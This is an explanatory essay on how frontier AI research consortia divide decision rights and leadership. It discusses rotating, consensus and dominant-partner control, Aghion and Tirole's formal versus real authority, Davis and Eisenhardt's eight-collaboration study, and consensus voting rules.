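# Who leads joint frontier AI research: rotating, consensus and dominant-partner control in consortia

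## What does it mean to lead a joint AI research project?

In a joint AI research project, several organisations put money, staff, data or computing power into the same research and share the results. The partners may be companies that develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of their day), universities, government laboratories or charities. Each keeps its own management, so nobody has an employer's ordinary powers over all of them. Someone still has to choose what the project works on, how much computing power it uses and whether outsiders can use the results. From here on, leading a project means controlling choices like these.

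### What counts as a consortium

A consortium is a group of three or more organisations that pool resources for shared research while remaining independent. Management scholars usually require only two members. Hayton and Olk (2013), in *Developing Alliance Formation Process Capabilities*, define research consortia as contractual alliances between two or more partners who share the costs and benefits of research and development. Tielemans (2013), in *Managing technology based consortia*, quotes an earlier definition by Olk, which has the same minimum but adds that the members share decision making. That condition is too restrictive here because it might exclude groups in which one member decides nearly everything, and those groups are part of what needs explaining.

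Adding a third member to an alliance changes who can block a decision. With two firms, either can stop a joint decision by refusing, because no majority can outvote it. With three, two can combine against one, and a refusal blocks the project only if the rules allow it.

In business, a joint venture is usually a new company that its parents own together, but American law uses the term much more broadly. The *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* applies it to any group of activities by two or more parties for purposes that range from theoretical analysis to building prototypes, testing products and exchanging research information. Most research consortia would fit this definition, and courts must then judge them by whether they are reasonable instead of treating them as automatically illegal under antitrust law. However, an agreement that restricts a member's other research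 falls outside the definition unless the partners reasonably need it to prevent misuse of the venture's know-how or results. The protection therefore covers control over the joint work but hardly extends to what members do in their own laboratories.

A standards body writes specifications that its members then implement separately. *Who Cooperates in Standards Consortia* (2013) describes formal standards bodies as very inclusive, trying to gather every participant in a market. A research consortium, by contrast, can turn applicants away, and its members have a shared research budget to fight over.

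A customer contract, under which one side pays and the other delivers, does not make a project joint. A laboratory that rents processors from a cloud company is only a customer, however large the bill. FasterCures' *Consortia-pedia* (2013), a survey of more than 250 medical research collaborations, made a similar distinction. It excluded efforts to evaluate a product that would benefit only one participant, as well as researchers who share independent results with no plan to integrate them.

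In *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?*, Majewski examined the contracts of 142 American research ventures. In some, the partners brought their scientists together. In others, each firm did its own portion at its own site, or the partners paid a third party to do all the research. Partners who outsource everything are in effect joint customers of whoever does the work. They still form a consortium if they set the goals together and share the results, but they hardly collaborate on the research itself.

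### The decisions that someone has to hold

A decision right is the recognised power to make a particular kind of choice. Research partners normally write these rights into a contract, which is mandatory for most EU research projects (Czech Academy of Sciences, *DESCA Model Consortium Agreement updated*, 2026). DESCA (2024), a model for such contracts, gives small and medium-sized projects a simple structure with a general assembly. OVGU's *Consortium Agreement*, a guide from the university in Magdeburg, lists matters the contract should settle, including intellectual property, payments, confidentiality, the duties of a steering committee and what to do about a partner who defaults.

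Frontier AI needs a somewhat different list of nine entries: goals, budget and compute, staffing, membership, intellectual property, publication, release, stopping and exit. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run models, and it is listed with the budget because it may be the scarcest resource the partners pool. Release means letting outsiders use a model, through a service or by giving out its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Stopping covers training runs and tests already under way, and exit covers what a departing member owes and may take with it.

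Different partners in a joint project can control different steps of a decision, so asking only who decides is too coarse. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides a decision into four steps: initiation (generating proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation and monitoring. Fama and Jensen observe that the same people usually initiate and implement. They hypothesise that when those people do not bear most of the financial consequences, organisations give ratification and monitoring to somebody else. This hypothesis applies to a laboratory that trains a shared model partly with its partners' money.

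For a consortium, it helps to keep three of these steps, which we can call proposing, deciding and checking, and to add a veto. A veto is weaker than the right to decide because its holder can block a change but cannot choose what happens instead. Four different parties can hold these rights over one request. For example, the laboratory running a training job might propose three more weeks of compute, and a budget committee might decide to approve them. Another member may be able to veto the extension because it breaks a spending cap, and an accountant later checks the usage records against what the committee approved.

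Medical consortia already work somewhat like this. FasterCures found that, typically, a steering committee of subject experts proposes project concepts, an executive committee approves them, and a board of directors keeps the consortium within its mission. Partners have reason to care how these decision rights are divided. *Governance structures and collective decision making* (2016), a chapter on public–private research partnerships, suggests that partners may join partly for the power they gain.

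### Ways of sharing the lead

The three models of leadership come from *Rotating Leadership and Collaborative Innovation* (Davis and Eisenhardt, 2011), which compared eight technology collaborations, each between two firms. Davis and Eisenhardt defined a major decision as any explicit choice that materially affected the collaboration. They noted whether one partner or both had made each decision, then looked at how control moved between phases of the work, such as from design to prototyping.

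Under dominant-partner leadership, one partner makes most major decisions throughout the project. Under consensus leadership, partners make most of them together, so each can in effect block a decision. Under rotating leadership, partners take turns controlling decisions alone, usually switching between phases. In Davis and Eisenhardt's account, the leading partner also sets the objectives and brings people into the work.

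The definitions have to be applied more loosely to consortia with three or more members. Leadership may rotate without ever reaching the smallest member. A board that decides by simple majority fits none of the three definitions neatly, because no single member can block or control its decisions.

Under split control, partners lead at the same time instead of taking turns as in rotation, and each controls the domain it knows best. For example, one laboratory might decide everything about data while another decides everything about safety tests. A neutral administrator is a separate organisation that the members set up to run the shared work on their behalf. FasterCures found that most medical consortia use an independent third party to manage governance and research.

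However, someone can run a project's work without leading it. Those medical consortia employ project directors who typically sit on the steering committee as observers without a vote. A chair who only calls meetings, keeps the speakers in order and records the outcome isn't leading either, because the outcome would have been the same under anyone else. If the role passes to a new member every six months while every major decision still needs everyone's consent, the consortium is under consensus leadership with a rotating chair. A chair who can break ties or keep a proposal off the agenda does have a share in leading, because those are powers to decide and to veto.

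The three labels describe who makes *most* decisions, so a consortium can follow one model for one decision and another for the next. For example, in a consortium of three laboratories, A might own the computers and train the model, B might supply data, and C might specialise in safety testing, with a small non-profit company as administrator. They might divide their rights as follows, where the last column names the pattern for that row only.

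| Decision | Proposes | Decides | Can veto | Checks | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Any laboratory | All three | Each | Administrator, against milestones | Consensus |
| Budget and compute | A | A | B or C, above a cap | Administrator, from usage records | Dominant partner |
| Staffing | Leader of the current phase | Leader of the current phase | The person's employer | Administrator | Rotating |
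| Membership | Any laboratory | All three | Each | Administrator, on security | Consensus |
| Intellectual property | Whoever wants a licence | Laboratory that contributed the know-how | Nobody | Administrator, from a register | Split control |
| Publication | The paper's writers | Leader of the current phase | Any laboratory whose secrets appear | C, for dangerous detail | Rotating |
| Release | A | All three | Each | An outside tester | Consensus |
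| Stopping | Anyone on the project | C alone | Nobody | A and B, afterwards | Split control |
| Exit | Departing laboratory | Departing laboratory | Nobody | Administrator, on debts and copied files | Each for itself |

In the stopping row, C has a stop right, which means it can halt a training run, test or release without the other partners' agreement. Unlike a veto, which prevents something from starting, a stop right interrupts something that would otherwise continue.

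Consensus is the most common pattern in these rows, and A alone controls only one decision. B and C might still think A has the most control, because the three can't pursue a goal they all agree on if A gives it no compute.

### Formal and real authority

Even an explicit right to decide can give its holder little control. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. They attribute the gap between the two to information.

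In another version of the three-laboratory example, a committee of all three votes on whether a training run continues. The run is on A's machines, and only A's engineers can read the training logs, which record errors and test scores during the run. When scores on a safety test drop, A's engineers tell the committee that the test is faulty and recommend continuing. B and C could vote no, but they can't check the claim, and a needless halt would waste money they have already paid, so they vote yes. The committee has formal authority over the run, but A has real authority.

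Aghion and Tirole model this with a principal, who holds the right to decide (here the committee), and an agent, who investigates and recommends (here A). Several projects are possible, and some are bad enough that nobody would choose blindly. The principal learns what each project is worth with probability *E*, the agent with probability *e*, and both must spend effort to raise their chances. The principal's favourite project is worth *B* to her. The agent's favourite is worth only *αB* to her, where *α*, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, measures how well their interests agree. Her expected payoff is then

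*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·αB* − *g*(*E*)

The first term covers cases in which she knows enough to choose for herself. The second covers cases in which only the agent does, and she approves his suggestion because it is her best option. The last term is the cost of informing herself.

In an invented example, if the committee understands one choice in ten (*E* = 0.1) and A understands nine in ten (*e* = 0.9), the committee decides 10% of choices on its own judgement and follows A's recommendation on 81%. In the other 9%, nobody knows enough and nothing goes ahead. With *α* at 0.7, the committee gets about 0.67*B* before costs. If it could read enough of the logs to raise *E* to 0.5, A's share would fall to 45% and the committee's payoff would rise to about 0.82*B*.

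Opening the logs to everyone is therefore the obvious remedy, but it may lower *e* as it raises *E*, because an agent who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate. If A's engineers cut back until *e* was also 0.5, the committee's payoff would drop to about 0.68*B*, erasing nearly all the gain. This trade-off between keeping control and encouraging initiative is the paper's main subject.

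According to Aghion and Tirole, the informed party is also stronger when its superiors are overloaded, when decisions are urgent, or when several superiors must all agree before they can intervene. The last condition describes a consensus committee fairly well, so a rule meant to give B and C equal standing can leave A freer than it would be under one attentive boss.

The model differs from a real training run in two ways, and both seem to make the real case worse for the committee. In the model, the fallback is inaction, which does no harm, whereas a run already under way continues until someone halts it. The model also assumes that the agent's favourite project has some value to the principal, which is why it makes sense to approve it unread. If A gains from pressing on while all three would suffer from an accident, B and C can no longer rely on that assumption, and they need either access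 to the logs or their own right to stop the run.

### Three kinds of joint AI work

Congress lists research, experimental production of models and prototypes, and testing as separate purposes of a joint venture, but allows one venture to combine them. Joint AI work divides in a similar way, and rights that suit one kind of work can be useless for another.

Partners who build a model together share one expensive process that produces one model. If they disagree halfway through, they cannot easily separate without losing much of what they have spent, so control of compute and the power to stop the work matter most. Release and exit are also linked, because a member that holds a copy of the weights can leave and use the model however it likes unless the contract and the security arrangements prevent it.

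Safety research, such as work on detecting deception by a model or interpreting its inner workings, is more easily divided among members. Two members who favour different approaches can often pursue both without each other's permission. The hard choices are about access and publication. Researchers may need to look inside a member's commercial model, and a paper that helps every developer fix a weakness may also show outsiders how to exploit it.

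Laboratories that test one another's systems may have no joint product. Each still owns its model and ordinarily decides whether to release it, while the tester has only a right to check it. Their agreement has to specify which version the tester receives, how much access it gets, who sees the findings and what happens after a bad result. In practice, the laboratory under test tends to have more authority, because it knows its system best and can often choose what to show. It can release the model despite an alarming report unless it has given the tester the right to stop the release.

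## Does alternating control between partners produce better research?

The main evidence for alternating control comes from the study by Davis and Eisenhardt that defined the three leadership models. They associate rotating leadership with more innovation, and both dominant-partner and consensus leadership with less. This result is a little surprising because every handover takes time and a partner that gives up control may struggle to get it back. The study covered only eight collaborations, so its result depends heavily on how the two researchers measured control and on what else the successful projects had in common.

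### How the study measured control

The collaborations took place between 2001 and 2006 and involved ten large computing and communications firms, which Davis and Eisenhardt gave Shakespearean pseudonyms. They deliberately chose partners that were likely to do well. Each firm was first or second in its market and had plenty of experience with alliances, and most of the pairs had dealt with each other before. Weak or inexperienced partners are therefore unlikely to explain any disappointing projects.

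Over 24 months, the researchers conducted 72 interviews with people from executives to engineers and checked the answers against thousands of pages of documents. Each collaboration went through five to eight phases of work, each lasting one to twelve months.

No phase contained more than six major decisions. The researchers counted an alternation whenever the firm making most of the one-sided decisions changed from one phase to the next. For example, in a project to build security features into computer circuits, Falstaff made all four major decisions while the partners drew up a roadmap, and Macbeth then made all three during design, which counts as one alternation.

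The researchers judged each collaboration by the new technologies it produced, US patent applications, changes to the partners' products, the market's reaction, and participants' ratings of its innovation out of ten. People on the same project mostly agreed on the rating, even across the two companies. The researchers also followed the effects on each firm for at least a year after the collaboration ended.

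In the table below, "changed objectives" is the number of times the partners added, dropped or replaced a strategic goal. "New participants" is the average share of people in a phase who had never worked on the collaboration before. The figures come from the paper's tables, which differ slightly from its text on Security and Mobile Email.

| Collaboration | Partners | Leadership | Alternations | Changed objectives | New participants | Patent applications | Rating |
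|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Macbeth, Falstaff | Rotating | 3 | 7 | 52% | 19 | 9 |
| Middleware | Ariel, Cleopatra | Rotating | 4 | 6 | 50% | 18 | 9 |
| VPN System | Rosalind, Prospero | Rotating | 3 | 8 | 29% | 18 | 7 |
| Mobile Email | Rosalind, Portia | Rotating | 3 | 8 | 31% | 13 | 7 |
| E-Commerce Tools | Lear, Mercutio | Dominant partner, partly rotating | 2 | 3 | 25% | 7 | 7 |
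| Wireless Networks | Macbeth, Falstaff | Consensus | 0 | 5 | 20% | 9 | 5 |
| Web Services | Lear, Ophelia | Dominant partner | 0 | 2 | 18% | 5 | 5 |
| VOIP Phone | Macbeth, Falstaff | Consensus | 0 | 1 | 8% | 4 | 2 |

All four rotating collaborations filed more patent applications than any non-rotating one, and each was rated at least as highly. The pattern is less clear in the middle of the table.

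### How one project changed hands

The VPN collaboration shows most clearly what a handover involves. A virtual private network (VPN) lets people securely reach their company's internal network from outside. Prospero was strong in software applications, while Rosalind made mobile devices and the operating system the VPN would run on. Neither had access to the other's source code.

Both firms agreed from the start that Prospero should control the design phase, because the applications would matter most to customers. Prospero's managers assumed they would keep control when the partners began building the platform. However, they had been urging Rosalind for years to adopt Linux, a freely available operating system, and they came to see that their applications would be much better if Rosalind rebuilt its system on Linux. Only Rosalind could do that, so Prospero's managers gave it the lead, even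 though they were used to making Rosalind take-it-or-leave-it offers and would probably lose their say over other decisions made during the same months.

Rosalind built the new system and then returned control to Prospero, whose team was better at designing the customer interface. Davis and Eisenhardt describe such handovers as planned, because the partners agree in advance that the other firm's skills suit the next phase better.

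The third handover was unplanned. Prospero was supposed to stay in charge while a joint team of engineers developed the applications, but several of its managers were also working on a large acquisition. When the acquisition ran into trouble, they stopped paying attention to the project. After weeks of silence, Rosalind's managers took over the joint team and told it to concentrate on mobile security, which was their speciality and their commercial interest. When Prospero's executives eventually returned, the project was on schedule and close to its milestones. A Prospero manager admitted that Rosalind had "really saved us", and industry analysts later called the mobile features the most distinctive part of the product.

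The successful collaborations generally had both planned and unplanned handovers, with the planned ones first. Davis and Eisenhardt suggest that the early handovers may prepare partners to adapt to the later ones. This seems plausible, but the VPN partners were also lucky. Rosalind used Prospero's absence to steer the product towards its own interests, which would look more like a takeover than a rescue if the result hadn't happened to fit what Prospero needed.

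### Why taking turns might help

Davis and Eisenhardt give a separate explanation for each of the three things they counted: alternations, changed objectives and new participants.

Alternating control is supposed to draw out each partner's strengths. A firm's managers know their own people and tools better than any outsider, so they can pick the right ones when they lead. They also have more reason to offer something valuable if they can decide how the project uses it. While the other partner leads, they still have a reason to help because they expect to build on the results when their turn comes.

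By contrast, Lear, a leading software developer, made every major decision in Web Services, which combined its software with the online database of Ophelia, an internet company. Lear had made a take-it-or-leave-it offer to do the development while Ophelia mostly just provided access to its data. Ophelia's managers accepted, hoping to influence Lear through personal relationships. Ophelia's engineers delivered what Lear requested, but its managers never mentioned that their search-engine division already had an elegant solution to one of the project's technical problems. One manager, who knew of the solution as the others did, explained that he "didn't want to stick my neck out". Lear's technical leaders later regretted missing it.

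The discouraged agent in Aghion and Tirole's model only investigates less, but Ophelia went further. It already had the answer and didn't tell Lear, which couldn't ask for a technology it had never heard of.

In Wireless Networks, by contrast, Falstaff and Macbeth agreed to decide everything together, as they had in an earlier, successful marketing collaboration. They talked at length but still misunderstood each other about whether Macbeth's circuits had to pass Falstaff's certification programme. Falstaff considered certification essential and believed Macbeth had fully committed to it, but Macbeth thought it had promised only to follow the programme's spirit. The circuits failed to meet the requirements and had to be redesigned before Falstaff could apply its knowledge of wireless interfaces.

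The problem arose because both firms wrongly thought they had reached a decision, and neither was responsible for making one. Nobody had used a veto. Rotation would have fixed this by putting one firm in charge, but a written specification might have worked too. The next section covers other drawbacks of consensus.

The second explanation concerns the project's goals. Research on innovation distinguishes deep search, which keeps building on familiar technology, from broad search, which brings in unfamiliar elements. A project needs both. Under rotation, the firm in charge pushes hard towards its own goals for a few months, and then the next leader takes that progress in another direction.

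Mobile Email worked this way. Portia led the roadmapping phase and wanted its email software to run on Rosalind's phones. Its managers soon realised that the phones needed a more modular design to support many wireless networks, so they added that as an objective. Rosalind led the next phase and found that the new design required changes to Portia's software. Portia was reluctant because the work would take a long time and bring in little revenue, but it agreed. The resulting product was more robust than their competitors' products, and neither partner had planned it at the outset.

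The goals barely changed under a dominant partner. Ophelia's managers tried to interest Lear in wider uses of web technology, but Lear refused. In Wireless Networks, some participants wanted to add objectives, but they needed approval from several business units in both companies and never got it. The partners eventually changed their objectives five times, as many as one might expect from a fairly adventurous project, but several of these changes made the project less ambitious, for example by reducing the number of features on a chip. The count in the table is therefore not very informative unless we also know whether the changes made the goals more or less ambitious.

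Finally, a new leader tends to bring in new people. During the design phase of the Security collaboration, Macbeth's chief technology officer enlisted a vice president, who enlisted two project managers, and so on until the chain reached Falstaff's security team. When Falstaff took over for prototyping, one of its vice presidents started a different chain. Six of the eight people in that phase were new to the collaboration. One was an engineering director who knew both Falstaff's product groups and Macbeth's security experts, and who made a noticeable difference to the work. The two firms' chief technology officers provided continuity.

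In Web Services, by contrast, Lear's project leaders always called the same Ophelia manager. The VOIP Phone partners, who were developing an internet telephone, wanted everyone involved in everything. Their meetings grew longer and more frequent, and several prominent technical experts who might have saved the project refused to join because they saw no reason to attend every marketing meeting.

These explanations are believable, but they don't all depend on rotation. A consensus project could excuse its engineers from marketing meetings, and a dominant partner could ask what its ally has available. Davis and Eisenhardt partly concede this in a footnote, writing that a dominant firm may have other ways to take its partner's perspective into account, while rotating leadership forces it to do so. If that's right, rotation is useful mainly for firms that wouldn't otherwise listen to their partners.

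### How much can eight cases show?

The four collaborations labeled "rotating" had the most patent applications of the eight. If the labels had been assigned at random, the chance of this would have been 1 in 70. That would be decent evidence on its own, but Davis and Eisenhardt developed their theory by going back and forth between it and these same cases, so the cases can't also test it independently. They present the theory as one that still needs an independent test.

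The cases also aren't independent. Macbeth and Falstaff formed three of the eight partnerships and account for 38 of the 72 interviews. This overlap helps in one way, because it lets us compare the same firms under different arrangements. The pair scored 9 when it rotated control, and 5 and 2 when it used consensus, so the difference can't be due to some companies being better at research. But both consensus cases come from this pair, so we don't know how consensus would have worked for other partners.

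Even within the pair, the difference in outcomes may reflect Macbeth being good at security and bad at radio. Wireless Networks depended on Macbeth's wireless chips, which were slow to develop. Davis and Eisenhardt describe VOIP Phone as another failed radio project for Macbeth, which later left the wireless communications market altogether. They reject the idea that some capabilities were harder to combine than others, because successful and unsuccessful projects involved similar ones. The capabilities were similar when classed as "circuits" and "systems", as they are in the study, but a firm can be excellent at one sort of circuit and poor at another.

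The dominant-partner cases have a similar problem because Lear was the dominant partner in all of them. It led Web Services throughout and E-Commerce Tools for most of the time. The bad experiences in these cases might reflect dominance in general, or an unusually overbearing company that made Ophelia's employees afraid to work with it.

Lear intended to run the E-Commerce Tools project alone, but control passed unexpectedly to its partner Mercutio in the fourth phase and later returned. Participants rated the collaboration 7 overall, with an 8 from Lear and a 6 from Mercutio. The VPN project received the same overall score and the same split between partners, yet Davis and Eisenhardt class E-Commerce Tools as medium and VPN as high. Their classification has some support, since E-Commerce Tools produced 7 patents against VPN's 18 and its products offered little value to either firm's customers.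 But by the participants' ratings, an accidental handover in a project otherwise dominated by one partner did about as well as deliberate rotation.

The two longest collaborations, at 45 and 42 months, both rotated control, and a longer project has more opportunities to file patents. The four rotating collaborations averaged 17 patent applications each, against 6 for the three with no alternations, a ratio of nearly three to one. Adjusting for duration reduces the ratio to roughly two to one, at about 0.48 applications per month against 0.25. Patent applications are in any case an imperfect measure, since Falstaff filed four during VOIP Phone, which produced no significant new technology.

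A harder problem is that success might cause handovers. When a project is going well, each firm has reason to want a turn leading it and to assign good people to it. When it's going badly, the partners may stop investing in it, as they did with VOIP Phone, or leave control with whoever is still willing to attend. Rotation would then be a result of good research, and imposing it on a struggling consortium would not improve its work.

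The order of events makes it less likely that reverse causation explains the whole link between alternating control and success. The VPN partners agreed on Prospero's first turn before they had any results, and Prospero gave up control of the platform because of work it hoped Rosalind would do. The later handover followed a failed acquisition that was unrelated to the project's progress. In E-Commerce Tools, control changed unexpectedly after a period of inward-looking management by Lear, and Davis and Eisenhardt credit the change with saving the project from total failure. Reverse causation is still possible, because Rosalind might not have taken over a project it considered worthless.

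Economic theory offers another reason not to treat alternation as a sign of health. In *Collaboration Between and Within Groups*, Iaryczower, Oliveros and Parihar model teams made up of several groups that must decide, without central control, whether to complete a project. In equilibrium, the groups can take turns being responsible for moving the project forward, but the model also produces inefficiently slow progress and inaction. Some projects that would benefit everyone remain unfinished however patient the participants are, and delay grows more than proportionally with the project's size. Responsibility for making progress isn't the same as control over decisions. Still, leadership of a large consortium could plausibly keep changing hands mainly because each laboratory is waiting for another to take the next expensive step.

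None of the five measures covers safety. Two of the projects made security products, but the researchers counted their patents and customers and didn't test how well the products resisted attack. Some of what made rotation productive could also make it riskier. A leader who recruits mostly new people gets fresh ideas, but the newcomers may not know about a worrying result from the previous phase. Davis and Eisenhardt's evidence therefore supports rotation as a way to discover more, but gives no reason to expect safer discoveries.

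### Are AI laboratories different enough?

Davis and Eisenhardt expect rotation to be most useful when each partner has skills the other lacks and the work is too unpredictable to know in advance which combination of skills will succeed. Otherwise, they say, dominant or consensus leadership may suit a collaboration better, given the drawbacks of repeated switching.

Frontier AI research clearly meets the second condition, but less obviously the first. A circuit maker and a network equipment maker need each other to build a secure network, whereas two companies that both train large language models employ similar researchers, use similar methods and rely on similar hardware. Suppose one of them runs the main training and then hands over to the other for post-training, the stage in which developers shape how a model behaves. If they're about equally good at post-training, the handover adds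 work and brings very little benefit.

Some technological overlap doesn't seem to prevent partners from innovating, since every pair in the study had at least one technology in common. Past competition didn't prevent it either. Four of the eight collaborations joined firms that had previously competed directly (three between Macbeth and Falstaff, and one between Rosalind and Portia). Two of these four were among the most innovative and two among the least.

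Mobile Email is probably the study's closest match to a partnership between rival AI laboratories, because both Rosalind and Portia made mobile devices. It had the fewest patent applications of the rotating collaborations, despite lasting 42 months, and one participant complained that it developed new technology more slowly than other email vendors. Its results were still reasonable, and better than those of any consensus case. But Mobile Email is probably more relevant than Security to the argument for rotation among AI companies.

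Partners are more likely to have complementary capabilities when they are different kinds of organisation. A chip designer, a model developer and a specialist in testing for dangerous abilities each know things that the others would take years to learn. Two model developers might also complement each other on a narrower topic, for example if one has better tools for inspecting a model's inner workings and the other is better at training models to refuse harmful requests. Rotation looks more promising for joint safety research of this kind than for building one large model together.

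Partners who build a model together face a further difficulty that the VPN partners largely avoided. When Rosalind led the platform phase, it worked on its own operating system with its own source code, which Prospero never needed to see. Partners in a shared training run can't separate their work so neatly. Whoever leads post-training needs the weights that the previous leader produced, so the handover transfers the project's most valuable asset. A partner could then be tempted to leave during its turn, a problem related to unequal contributions and high stakes.

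Differences in size matter too. Large drug companies often work with small biotechnology firms, and Davis and Eisenhardt suspect that the large companies' settled decision-making routines make it hard for them to give up control. These partnerships would therefore get only part of the benefit of rotation, though they might still bring in a variety of people. A large AI company working with a small non-profit laboratory would be in much the same position, especially if the company also owned the computers.

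### What happens with a third partner

With two partners, whoever isn't leading knows that its turn is next. With three, somebody may be waiting while the other two make plans.

Davis studied six groups of three firms in the computer industry in *The Group Dynamics of Interorganizational Relationships* (2016). He argues that researchers usually treat an alliance of several partners as a collection of independent pairs, and so overlook how a third firm can interfere with the other two's work. In two of the three arrangements he found, the firms worked either as a single team or in separate pairs at the same time. Both led to mistrust and conflict, and those groups innovated little and ended up with weaker relationships.

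Davis's article *Cyclical Approaches to Innovative Collaborations*, in the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge, describes one group that worked as a single team. Its prospects were excellent because the partners had all collaborated successfully in pairs before. Then one firm wanted to speed up the schedule to beat a competitor, and the partners also argued about whether to invite their sales executives. They settled these disputes with compromises that made the project less focused. After two mostly unproductive years, they gave up and never tried to work together again.

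Working in parallel pairs was meant to prevent this sort of quarrel. In one group, however, a firm started asking about a collaboration it wasn't part of. Soon all three firms were in unplanned negotiations, and deadlines slipped. An executive at the largest firm pressed everyone to finish before they had met their targets, and the results fell far short of the original proposal.

The successful groups used what Davis calls group cycling. They worked in one pair at a time, changed partners when they completed a piece of work, and used the results of each pairing in the next. An earlier version of the research, *Group Dynamics and Interorganizational Relationships*, identifies two reasons this worked. Each pair temporarily excluded the third firm, which let the pair choose which of that firm's ideas and technologies to use. The groups also linked the pairings, which assured the excluded firm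 that its turn would come and that the separate pieces of work would combine into a whole.

In one group of three firms, two excluded the industry's giant from the first phase, which lasted two and a half years, to develop their project without interference from its managers. After that, the three cycled through different pairings. They completed 11 collaborations and never planned more than one or two pairings ahead.

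Group cycling among three partners differs from rotating leadership because it changes which partners take part. In the two-firm study of rotating leadership, both partners stay in the project and control passes between them. In group cycling, either firm in a pair might be in control, or both together. A group could rotate both its pairs and the control within each pair, but evidence for one practice isn't automatically evidence for the other.

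The new study also shares a weakness with the old one. According to INSEAD Knowledge, all six groups included the same dominant firm, which Davis again calls Lear. The successful groups may have found a good way for three firms to collaborate, or only a good way to stop a dominant firm from taking over. Either would be relevant to an AI consortium with one dominant member, but only the first would apply to a consortium of equals.

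Cycling also gets harder as a consortium grows. Davis notes that groups of more than three are rare in this industry. Three partners can form three pairs, but six can form fifteen. If the pairs worked one after another, a laboratory might wait years for its turn. Running several pairs at once would shorten the wait but bring back the parallel dealings that caused suspicion in the unsuccessful groups. A large consortium would probably have to cycle through small teams instead of pairs, and Davis's results don't show whether that works.

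He is clear that cycling needs good faith. The firms he studied were willing to sit out a round because they could be fairly sure of other chances to work together. An AI laboratory that believes the next model will decide who leads the industry has much less reason to be patient. A partner that sits out also can't see what the others are doing. In smartphone development it loses some influence, but if the other two partners are training a dangerous model, it shares the risk without being able to check their work.

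### Handing over by phase or by calendar

In both studies, partners handed over control when a phase finished or when a pairing had delivered its results, rather than on a fixed date.

Large physics experiments often change leaders on fixed dates. At ATLAS, one of the big detectors at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, representatives of the member institutes elect a spokesperson to lead the whole collaboration for a two-year term, renewable once. Physicists build upgrades, collect data and analyse earlier results at the same time, so no phase ends for everybody at once. A calendar date is therefore about the only changeover point that all the institutes can recognise.

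Electing a person also differs from giving a company its turn. The ATLAS spokesperson is elected by the institutes and leads on behalf of all of them. When Rosalind led the VPN project, it answered only to its own management and made choices that suited its own strategy. Under Davis and Eisenhardt's theory, that freedom leads a firm to contribute its best technology. An elected leader who has to consider everyone's interests would probably be fairer, but might be worse at producing the sudden changes of direction that made Mobile Email inventive. A consortium that adopts fixed terms may therefore not get the benefits of alternating control between firms.

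When leadership rotates on a fixed schedule, partners take their turns regardless of what they are good at, and a handover may interrupt work that is hard to interrupt. If three laboratories each lead for six months, and one starts a five-month training run in the fourth month of its turn, its successor inherits the run half-finished. The new leader then has to judge whether strange results are normal without having chosen the settings. The old leader had little reason to worry about problems that would appear only after the handover.

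Handing over by phase avoids this, because the leader who begins a run also finishes it. But someone has to decide when a phase is over, and the current leader has the best information and an interest in staying. It can always say that the design needs another month. Davis and Eisenhardt dated each phase to the month by asking people from both companies when the work had started and stopped, but partners in the middle of a dispute may not agree so easily. One reasonable compromise is to tie the handover to a result that the partners define in advance, such as a completed run, and to set a final date after which the leader must hand over or get the others' consent to continue.

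Neither method deals with a leader who stops leading. The VPN project had no rule for this, and Rosalind waited weeks before taking over from Prospero. An elected leader can get busy with other work just as easily, and without a deputy the post might in practice stay empty until the term ends. Weeks without a leader did little harm to a networking product, but during a training run they could mean that a model keeps training while its engineers don't know whose permission they need to stop it.

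## When does deciding by consensus work, and what does it cost?

Consensus leadership avoids handovers, but every major decision waits until several organisations agree. Both consensus-led collaborations in Davis and Eisenhardt's study went badly, but each involved only two firms, so they don't show how consensus works in a larger group. Technical standards bodies and big physics experiments are more informative because they have many members and make many decisions collectively.

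### What partners mean by consensus

The strictest form of consensus is unanimity, where a proposal passes only if every partner accepts it. Any one partner can therefore block a proposal, however weak its reasons.

Many organisations that claim to decide by consensus don't require unanimity. In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, Farrell and Simcoe (2009) quote the definition used by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which requires the "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" by any important part of the interests concerned. To block consensus, a lone objector therefore has to raise a substantial problem, keep pressing it after the others have tried to resolve it, and represent an important interest.

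Someone has to judge whether an objection meets that standard. In the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, the chair of the working group does this. The IETF looks for "rough consensus", which it has never formally defined. According to Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2010), the term implies support from well over 51% of active participants. The chair can declare a consensus despite an objection, and the objector can then appeal to a steering group. One person can still block progress, and according to an IETF document quoted by Farrell and Simcoe, the organisation has no effective way to handle this without also silencing people who have a genuine reason to reopen a decision.

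The third version is consensus with a fallback vote, in which partners vote only if they can't agree. ISO lets two-thirds of its participating members approve a draft, provided they have made every attempt to resolve the negative votes. OASIS, a consortium that develops software standards, requires two-thirds to approve and allows no more than a quarter to object. Under the OASIS rule, three members out of ten could block a proposal that the other seven supported, but two could not. In a group of three, one objector is a third of the members, so each member would in effect have a veto.

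Consensus leadership means that each partner can block a decision, but strictly speaking, only unanimity guarantees this. Under either of the looser rules, a partner who objects has to persuade a chair or find allies.

### Why agreement gets harder as a consortium grows

Suppose each partner independently accepts a typical proposal with probability 0.9. The chance that all *n* partners accept it is then 0.9ⁿ. The table compares this with the chance of approval under two more lenient rules.

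| Partners | Everyone must accept | All but one must accept | Two-thirds must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 99% | 81% |
| 5 | 59% | 92% | 92% |
| 10 | 35% | 74% | 99% |
| 20 | 12% | 39% | Over 99% |

If decisions must be unanimous, a group of twenty partners will reject most proposals even when each partner is fairly agreeable. To pass as many proposals as two such partners would, each of the twenty would have to accept about 99% of them.

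Real partners share some views, though, so they agree more often than they would if they judged independently. If everyone rejects the same tenth of proposals and accepts the rest, 90% pass unanimously, however many partners there are. In a less extreme case, everyone rejects the same 5% of proposals and each partner judges the rest independently, still accepting 90% overall. Then 55% of proposals pass unanimously with ten partners and 32% with twenty.

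Opposed interests have the reverse effect. If ten partners each object to a different tenth of the proposals, nothing passes, even though nine of the ten support each one. Rival AI companies might face a mild version of this problem when they choose which techniques to share, because each could be willing to share everything except its own speciality.

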